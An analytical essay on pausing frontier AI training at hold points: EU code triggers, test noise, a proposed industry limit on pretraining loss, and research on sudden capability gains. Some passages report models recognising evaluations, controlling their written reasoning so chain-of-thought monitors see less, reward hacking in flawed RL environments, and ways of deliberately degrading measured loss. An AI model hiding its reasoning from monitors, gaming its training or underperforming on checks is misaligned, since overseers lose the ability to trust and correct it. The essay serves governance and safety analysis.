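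These trigger points determine when a company tests a model, but do not require it to pause training. If the results are worrying, the company broadens or deepens its assessment, or begins a full risk assessment. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and repeat it if something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, it generally has to send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

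A separate measure can stop training. Signatories "will only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its sale or use, if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They must also add a safety margin for later gains in capability and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability.

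As written, the EU code is stricter than Google's framework, because unacceptable risk blocks further development. In practice, the company sets the criteria, applies them and decides whether it may continue. The code's listed responses to unacceptable risk are new protections, another round of assessment and limits on market access, but it does not mention suspending a training run. The AI Office normally does not receive the company's reasons for proceeding until the model goes on the market, after the main training run is over.

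### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to its AI Act help site, it can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce risk. It can also fine a company or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

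The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and plans to use its formal powers where these are not enough. If a company offers commitments during a more formal dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A promise to stop training at certain points could perhaps become enforceable this way.

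Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* does not mention stopping a training run. The Commission might argue that a pause is a "mitigation measure", but it could demand one only after an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article's other measures are to enforce the developer's existing duties and to limit the model's availability on the market. A developer that learns its model will be among the most advanced has to tell the Commission, which may therefore hear of a run early enough to ask questions, but the run can continue while the Commission waits for answers.

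### Noise in a single test

A capability trigger also depends on a test score, which partly reflects chance. If a test has n independent tasks and the model's true success rate is p, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For 100 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of results will fall within 10 points of the true rate, so the same model could easily score 43% on one set of tasks and 56% on another. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. With 12 tasks, the number of hard challenges in Google's cyber test, the standard error is about 14 points.

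Suppose a 100-task test triggers an alert at a score of 50. A model with a true success rate of 45% will trigger the alert about 18% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 55% will fail to trigger it about 13% of the time. A missed alert is more serious than a false alarm because training continues for another full interval before the next test, which may correct the mistake.

Small tests are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 simulated attacks. If these 13 were a random sample of similar attacks, a model that could complete 20% of such attacks would fail all 13 about one time in eighteen (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The result makes a high success rate very unlikely, but does not show that the rate is close to zero.

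The EU code lists large enough samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs among the signs of a rigorous evaluation. But it exempts the lighter tests at trigger points from the appendix that sets its evaluation standards. The tests most likely to take place during training may therefore be the noisiest.

### Repeated looks and false alarms

Testing more often makes a false alert more likely. Clinical researchers know this problem well because they often examine a trial's results before it ends. If a drug has no effect and they apply an ordinary 5% significance test each time, the chance of at least one false positive rises with each test.

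| Number of looks | False alarms when each look adds to the same data | False alarms when every test is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |

The middle column is the classic result for clinical trials. It rises more slowly than the last column because each analysis includes the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree. The last column is 1 − 0.95ᵏ for k independent tests. Tests of successive checkpoints could fall near either column, or even below both. Their errors are nearly independent if the questions are new each time, but reusing questions that happen to suit the model will inflate its score on every test.

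Trial designers deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. A single analysis normally requires a result 1.96 standard errors from no effect. With five equally strict looks, the threshold rises to about 2.41. Another common design starts at about 4.56 standard errors and relaxes to 2.04 by the last look. An error-spending rule is more flexible because researchers can add or move looks without exceeding a total error limit, say 5%. They fix that limit in advance, along with a formula for how much of it they may have used by the time a given share of the data has arrived.

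Stricter thresholds delay the alert during a training run. If the model's true score on the 100-task test, which has a standard error of 5 points, rises by half a point a day, moving from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors raises the alert score by about 2 points and delays the alert by four or five days. Under the design that starts strictly, the first alert score is 13 points higher, a gain that would take 26 days of training. These delays are approximate because the trial figures count errors in both directions, while a hold would respond only to high scores.

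A trigger in a training run should be sensitive to a surprising score at an early checkpoint, because the score may be the first sign that a new method works far better than planned. Requiring strong evidence for an early stop would therefore be a mistake, though it suits a drug trial, where stopping early on thin evidence could put a useless drug on the market.

A better arrangement for a hold is to keep the first alarm sensitive, stop training when it sounds, and repeat the test with more and different questions before deciding whether to continue. Suppose a run has five tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each repeat takes three days. The expected delay from false alarms is 5 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.75 days, less than 1% of the 90-day run in the earlier example. The delay would be longer for tests that need human experts or laboratory work, because they take longer to repeat.

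### The interval inside a capability trigger

A capability trigger can only be set off by a test, so if a model passes the alert score the day after one test, nobody will know until the next. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its early-warning tests, it promised to run them "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". The frequency needed depends on how fast the model is improving and how long the company needs to respond.

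Let D be the score at which the model becomes dangerous, g its gain in points per day, t the number of days between tests and r the number of days needed to run a test and act on it. If training continues throughout, and m is a margin for noise, then

alert score ≤ D − g × (t + r) − m.

Suppose D is 80, the model gains half a point a day, tests take place every 20 days, the response takes 10 days and the noise margin is 8 points. The alert score can be no higher than 80 − 15 − 8 = 57. If the model starts gaining a full point a day, the limit falls to 42. A developer that keeps the alert at 57 must then test every 5 days, or the model may become dangerous before anyone has acted. If the developer pauses training from the start of each test until it has acted on the result, the response time r drops out of the formula, and the alert could be as high as 62 at the original rate of half a point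 a day.

The formula relies on one score to track the danger, which is optimistic for a test made of separate tasks. It also requires the developer to know g in advance, although the tests may be the developer's first evidence that g has changed. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its safety buffer, which it measured in effective compute rather than test points.

Google's tests are mostly tied to its releases, Microsoft's are tied to the stages of training, and signatories of the EU code choose their own test points. In all three systems, the time between tests can therefore be long during pretraining. Engineers can easily measure pretraining loss every day, which makes the gap between measurements much shorter, though they would still need time to respond.

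## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use pretraining loss to set common limits on development. The essay included OpenAI's own loss record. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's loss record and argued against relying on loss alone.

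### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same held-out text from its own codebase. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and loss barely changed for almost three years after that. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at 0.876. As Mowshowitz pointed out, GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

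Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology press account of the exchange, gives losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki linked a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics.

GPT-4 had a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning its uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's perplexity was about 2.1. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of almost exactly 2. He does not know what those capabilities will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Past loss values are little help in predicting them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying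 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values.

### How a loss limit would work as a hold point

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's essay. He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development, in a measure every laboratory can track, and states what developers must achieve before they go past it. More limits would follow, and he suggests building them on "perplexity and other measurements".

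Under the proposal, developers could go past the limit once monitoring reaches a sufficient milestone. They now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki expects such methods to work less well as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. He gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a sufficient milestone.

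Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70, a figure Pachocki does not specify, and one of them begins the 90-day run from the earlier example. Its engineers save a checkpoint each day and measure its loss on an agreed text. Late in pretraining, loss falls from 0.72 to 0.70 over 20 days, or 0.001 a day, so daily measurements would detect the crossing within about 0.001 of the limit. If the run crosses 0.70 on day 46, the hold begins that day. With fixed holds on days 23, 45 and 68, the developer would train for another 22 days before the next hold, finishing pretraining and starting the RL stage.

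A nuclear plant's owner can finish the required work, submit the evidence and ask for permission to continue, but an AI developer held at 0.70 might do everything right and still have to wait, because the milestone depends on a research advance that perhaps nobody has made. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Manheim's post, doubted that anyone knew how to get strong evidence that resuming was safe, or would find out soon. If he is right, the hold would last indefinitely, or commercial pressure would lead to an easier milestone.

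Several parts of a working hold point are missing from the proposal:

- It names nobody to verify the measurement, and nobody to decide whether the field has reached the milestone.
- It does not choose the text on which developers would measure loss. OpenAI's own codebase is an unlikely choice for its competitors.
- It does not explain whether a developer at the limit could continue with reinforcement learning, or start a new pretraining run that stops just short of the limit.

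Manheim reports that Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal. Sam Altman, its chief executive, nevertheless endorsed the idea of common limits. Mowshowitz quotes him linking this idea to an agreement with the White House under which laboratories would establish safety standards. That agreement might at least provide a place to negotiate the missing parts.

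### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR published an analysis of the record. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain report that loss falls by about 0.156 a year on the line that begins in February 2026, 7.1 times the rate of 0.022 a year on the earlier line. The estimate is uncertain because the later line depends on only a few models. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

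At the faster rate, OpenAI's released models would go from 0.761 to 0.70 in a little under five months and reach 0.68 about six weeks later. At the older rate, they would take about 2.8 years to reach 0.70 and another 11 months to reach 0.68, so a committee that planned its first limit in 2025 would have expected to have years to prepare for it.

Growth in compute does not easily explain the change. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before, so steady growth in compute should produce smaller yearly improvements. Either OpenAI increased its compute much faster than before, or it found more efficient methods and better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how much data can contribute. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and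 public text from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in a frontier run, so the proportions at OpenAI could be very different.

AI may be responsible for some of the gain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an earlier METR report, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If the same is happening at OpenAI, loss could keep falling quickly, because each better model would help build the next.

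In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued for a more ordinary explanation, that two years of human research had matured at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all its accumulated improvements, and used computing power it had previously been unable to use. gw did not claim to know that this was true, but called it the explanation to beat and criticised METR for leaving it out.

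Anthropic's loss record gives gw's account some support. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, loss on Anthropic's own test fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the company's strongest unreleased model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. This rough comparison of end points suggests that Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of about 2.4. If AI-driven research alone had caused OpenAI's sevenfold change, Anthropic would probably have seen a similar jump. A backlog at OpenAI would explain why the change there was so much larger.

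The break could also partly reflect the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used a small amount of held-out text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubted this. The cause matters for setting a limit because a backlog runs out, whereas research that speeds itself up does not. A daily measurement would work in either case, but the time to prepare for the hold would differ greatly.

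### What loss does well

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心 lists the main arguments for using it to pace development. Loss summarises broad ability in one number and reaches a ceiling more slowly than ordinary benchmarks. It can also warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers. Experiments are needed to determine how closely sudden abilities follow loss.

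Loss is also a much better guide than raw compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world on release, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and often far less. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. A hold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would then never stop it. Anthropic has called for a lower legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. A loss limit would not need revising as methods improved, because a more efficient run would reach it sooner.

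### Gains that loss does not register

The first of Kaplan's three objections is that a limit on pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. His evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, such an index combines many benchmarks on one scale, even when testers have not run every model on every benchmark. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. In a simple version,

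expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model has an even chance on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. The calculation finds the values of C and D that best fit all the known results together.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
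| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss changed by 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. For comparison, Anthropic's strongest unreleased model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Across the three Claude models, the score rose by 10 points with no change in loss.

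The scores are not fully comparable, because Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one, and a point at the bottom of the scale may not represent the same amount of ability as a point at the top. Neither problem plausibly explains the gap between GPT-4o and o3, since both are OpenAI models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar pattern in the public index, where the best score grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss barely changed in that period.

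In January 2025, the legal paper *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that most planned AI laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining has since become a major source of progress again, so a rule that covered only the later stages of training would also have missed much of that progress.

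A rule with two triggers would do better. If it required a hold when loss fell to 0.88 or the index reached 140, GPT-4.5 would have met the first condition, o1 and o3 the second, and GPT-4o neither. The loss trigger would take effect during pretraining, but the index trigger would require testers to examine checkpoints throughout the RL stage, with the delay and noise of ordinary capability tests.

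### Pressure towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards a more dangerous way of making progress. A developer at the limit could take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it with much more reinforcement learning. It could even add ordinary next-token prediction to the reinforcement learning stage and continue pretraining under another name.

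Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, known as environments, and a badly designed environment can teach a model to get a high score in ways its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. With more intensive training, a model would exploit each flaw more thoroughly.

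As evidence that stronger base models might be safer, Kaplan compared four Claude models that entered post-training at around the same time. Anthropic's automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, and lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan interprets this to mean that a more capable base model learns the general point of its alignment training instead of a set of narrow habits.

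This evidence is weak. A comparison of four models from one company cannot separate the effect of a better base model from other differences between the models. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of evaluations, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

Pachocki's concern about monitoring supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Anthropic saw a related change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. According to 机器之心, Kaplan replied that pretraining will also improve the models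 that do the monitoring. Better monitors could plausibly catch more bad actions, but they cannot read reasoning that a model never wrote down.

The two companies therefore disagree about which stage adds more risk, and neither has published evidence that would settle it. A limit on both stages would remove the incentive to move effort from one to the other, but laboratories could still use a hold to find better ways to train models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Stein-Perlman made the same objection to any limit on what developers may train, and prefers caps on compute. Once the hold ended, better training methods could quickly carry the next run far past the old limit.

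### Why loss per token is not comparable

OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2. The lower figure does not show that Anthropic's model is better, because each company tests on its own code and uses its own tokenizer.

The program that divides text into tokens is called a tokenizer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can usually cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict because it contains more text. If a tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into three pieces, the last is almost certain once the model has seen the first two, and this easy prediction lowers the average loss per token. Manheim pointed out that Anthropic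 uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A common limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner, even if the two companies' models predicted text equally well.

The solution is to divide the total loss by something that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. Loss uses natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, so the conversion to bits also requires dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693:

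bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) / average bytes per token.

Suppose two developers test their models on the same text:

- Developer A has a loss of 0.76 per token, and its tokens average 4 bytes. This gives 0.76 / 0.693 / 4 ≈ 0.274 bits per byte.
- Developer B has a loss of 0.60 per token, and its tokens average 3 bytes. This gives 0.60 / 0.693 / 3 ≈ 0.289 bits per byte.

B's model looks much better per token but is slightly worse at predicting the text. A limit of 0.70 per token for A equals about 0.253 bits per byte. The equivalent limit for B is 0.70 × 3/4 = 0.525 per token. If the rule used 0.70 for everyone, B would already have passed the limit. A third developer could choose 5-byte tokens and train until its loss reached 0.70, by which point its model would be far better than A's at the same limit.

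The same problem could affect comparisons between one company's models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published record may not correct for the change. If the newer tokens were longer, the uncorrected figures would understate the progress between those two models. The tokenizer change would not explain the fall in 2026, which came long after it.

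Expressing loss in bits per byte does not make figures from different texts comparable. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 predicted equally difficult code equally well, OpenAI's tokens would have to be more than three times as long as Anthropic's. That difference seems too large, so Anthropic's test text is probably much easier to predict, perhaps because it is more repetitive. As oaoage notes, outsiders can compare how the two curves change but not their values.

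### A shared private test set

An inspector could test every developer's model on the same text, kept secret so that nobody could train on it. This would remove differences between test sets, and measuring loss in bits per byte would correct for differences between tokenizers. The result would still depend on how closely each developer's training data resembled the test text.

Patel and Han had this problem in their own experiments. Their models were trained on different text, so they could not fairly compare them by loss on a fixed set and used ten benchmarks instead. The choice of text can decide which model ranks higher. If model A needs 0.24 bits per byte for code and 0.60 for prose, while model B needs 0.28 and 0.55, then A ranks higher on code and B ranks higher on prose.

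| Test text | Model A | Model B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% code, 20% prose | 0.312 | 0.334 | A |
| 20% code, 80% prose | 0.528 | 0.496 | B |

Only A would have to stop under a limit of 0.32 on the first text, and only B under a limit of 0.50 on the second. Each developer would lobby for a mixture of texts that favoured it, and an authority worried about biological weapons would want more biology text than a software company might accept. The inspector could set a separate limit for each kind of text, but that would mean negotiating more numbers.

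The test text is also hard to keep secret. The developer can copy it if the test runs on the developer's own machines, but if the inspector runs the test elsewhere, the developer has to hand over a checkpoint of its most valuable model. A sealed computer on the developer's premises might satisfy both parties, but daily measurements over a long run would create many chances for a leak. Replacing the text regularly would limit the damage, although each new text would need to be calibrated against the old one to set an equivalent limit.

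### Making loss worse on purpose

A developer facing a loss limit wants its model to look worse, unlike most benchmark cheating, which aims to make a model look better. Stein-Perlman objected that a developer could surely raise perplexity easily while only trivially hurting the abilities it cares about.

One way to raise a model's reported loss without retraining is to slightly flatten the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, keeping their order the same. Raising the loss from 0.69 to 0.71 requires multiplying the correct token's probability by an average factor of e^(−0.02), a reduction of about 2%. A token that had a 50% chance would now have 49%. If the model always chooses its most probable token, it produces the same text as before, but its loss is now above a limit of 0.70. An inspector with access to the full probabilities could detect this by sharpening them again and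 checking whether the loss fell.

Kaplan's second objection concerns subtler changes that might not be deliberate. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of pretraining, and this lowers loss noticeably. A developer can change that final phase so that loss stays higher but the model is no weaker after reinforcement learning. It can add other training goals, or use methods such as text diffusion, in which the model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. It can also leave the test text in a format unfamiliar to the model. Any of these changes may have a legitimate purpose, so an inspector would struggle to prove bad faith.

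The learning rate can make the measured loss misleading even when developers are honest. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may have a loss of 0.72 and reach 0.69 after a short final phase in which the learning rate is lowered. A hold based on the raw loss would come too late, because the developer would be only a few days of training from the better model. An inspector could require the developer to copy each checkpoint, put the copy through a standard final phase, and use the resulting loss. This would give earlier warning and make some of Kaplan's examples harder to exploit, but each measurement would take longer and use more compute.

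Manheim replied to Stein-Perlman that most other plausible measures would be easier to game than the perplexity of a pretrained model. He conceded that a developer could game perplexity fairly trivially by sabotaging results on a particular dataset. He also agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was "fundamentally insufficient", and thought the right starting point was to stop all training until there were agreed rules.

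Kaplan, by contrast, argues that pretraining loss is easier to manipulate than capability scores. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it worse. To lower a score such as AECI, a developer has to sell a weaker product or misreport its results, and auditors are more likely to catch misreporting. This argument is convincing for models on the market. During a training run, however, there are no customers, and a developer can get a low capability score by putting little effort into elicitation. Manheim may well be right about hold points during training, provided the inspector controls the test text and can examine the model's probabilities.

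### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what finished models can do. These include general capability after all training, measured on an index such as AECI, and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, which are directly relevant to Pachocki's condition for release. Kaplan would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain in it. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and other developers.

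The last group builds on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which suggested tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These measurements would help detect a laboratory that had stopped at a loss limit but was rapidly improving its methods. But they are harder to use as a trigger for a single training run because they describe the whole company.

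Outside evaluators would check the results. Both companies have committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access inside the organisation. At Anthropic, they would come from several organisations and have about the same access as its own risk assessors. They could test unreleased models, which may accelerate research the most. They could also fill the role of verifier that Pachocki left open, although access to a model does not include the authority to stop its training.

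Kaplan also connects these measures to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a pause after training. A laboratory would wait some days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for AI research, so that evaluators could test its safety and abilities. This is a fixed hold at the end of a run, when reinforcement learning is complete and capability tests are most reliable. It would catch the kind of gain that separated o3 from GPT-4o, but only after the developer had trained the model and had to protect its weights.

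## What experiments show about capability gains between checkpoints

Testers could find a dangerous ability earlier at holds during a run than at a pause after training, if the ability grows slowly enough to show signs at one hold before it becomes dangerous between that hold and the next. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how suddenly abilities appear, and the answer depends partly on what they measure.

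### Sudden jumps between models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected test results for several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, and plotted each model's score against its training compute. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near chance as compute grew and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, and LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to do so. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

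A chance-level score can be a misleading guide to how a larger model will perform. GPT-3 performed at chance on a test of word meanings in context, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with more scale but without the architectural change they had proposed.

However, each point on these graphs is a separate finished model, and the points are far apart. Training GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and training its 175-billion-parameter version took 3.1 × 10²³, more than 13 times as much, with no model between them. An ability that improved steadily across that gap would look like a jump. Checking at every fourfold rise in compute would have given at least one measurement within the gap.

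### The choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If a test gives no credit for a partly correct answer, then, treating the tokens as independent,

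accuracy ≈ pⁿ.

A steady improvement in p produces a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, and the effect is stronger for longer answers.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting 5 steps right | Chance of getting 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by how many digits were wrong, and the apparent jump in ability with model size became a smooth rise. They then kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, and found that even the small models were above chance. A model that answers correctly 1% of the time will score zero on more than a third of 100-question tests, so a test of that size cannot reliably detect the ability. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps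 appeared under two metrics, one that required an exact match with the correct answer and one that gave full marks or none on multiple-choice questions.

For a real attack, though, strict scoring may be appropriate, since an attacker who completes 19 of 20 necessary steps has failed. The last column of the table is therefore a reasonable picture of how danger could grow. A modest improvement in the success rate on each step, from 90% to 99%, takes the whole attack from rarely working to usually working. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google's 13 simulated attacks, a result that is hard to interpret for the same reason. If each attack had 20 steps, a model with an 80% chance on each step would still fail all 13 about 86% of the time.

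An early-warning test should therefore record whether the model succeeded, how far it got, and how much probability it gave to the correct answer. The last two measures can rise while the success rate is still zero, but they don't necessarily show when the model will start to succeed. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models' loss on the correct answers fell while their accuracy stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise.

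### Abilities that appear below a given loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used pretraining loss to study when abilities appear. Model size is a poor guide to this because a small model with more training can match a large one with less. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and architecture. They tested three of the models at checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, less than 2% of each run.

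Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the 12 tasks Du and colleagues used. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in both languages. On these, all three models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. Models of different sizes had nearly the same scores at the same loss. Du and colleagues tested Schaeffer's explanation by rescoring the two exams with continuous metrics, and the turning point remained.

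These results are encouraging for hold points. The checkpoints were close enough together to reveal a sudden jump in ability, but performance mostly climbed slowly after a threshold. A hold near that threshold would have caught the ability while it was still weak. However, nobody knew the threshold was a loss of 2.2 until models had crossed it, and the figure applies only to the text and tokenizer used in the experiment.

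*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even when their architectures and tokenizers differ, as long as their pretraining data is the same. Frontier developers change their data all the time, so they would have to locate the loss threshold for each capability again. Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and capability. For example, OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

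Capabilities can also change irregularly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, or rose suddenly. On one question-answering test, switching the held-out text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. Loss milestones are therefore more useful for prompting capability tests than for replacing them.

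### Chance in a single run

Two runs with the same data and design can acquire an ability at different times because they start from different random weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on counting and addition. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with models that had learned to handle longer problems than they saw in training in one and models that had not in the other. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, although a graph with one model per size could show a sudden jump.

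They repeated the experiment with a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last layers with random weights 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions:

- With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format.
- With 10%, some copies still failed, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing.
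- Above 20%, all 80 performed around or above that level.

The two clusters at 10% remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so strict scoring cannot fully explain them. A small trial run, or even the previous full run, may therefore not show a developer when the next run will gain an ability.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest jumps within individual runs. The study used Pythia, a set of open models with checkpoints every 1,000 steps over 143,000 training steps, and ten versions of each size with different random starts. The tasks were very simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct answer stayed tiny, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Larger models learned sooner on average, but the timing varied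 between random starts.

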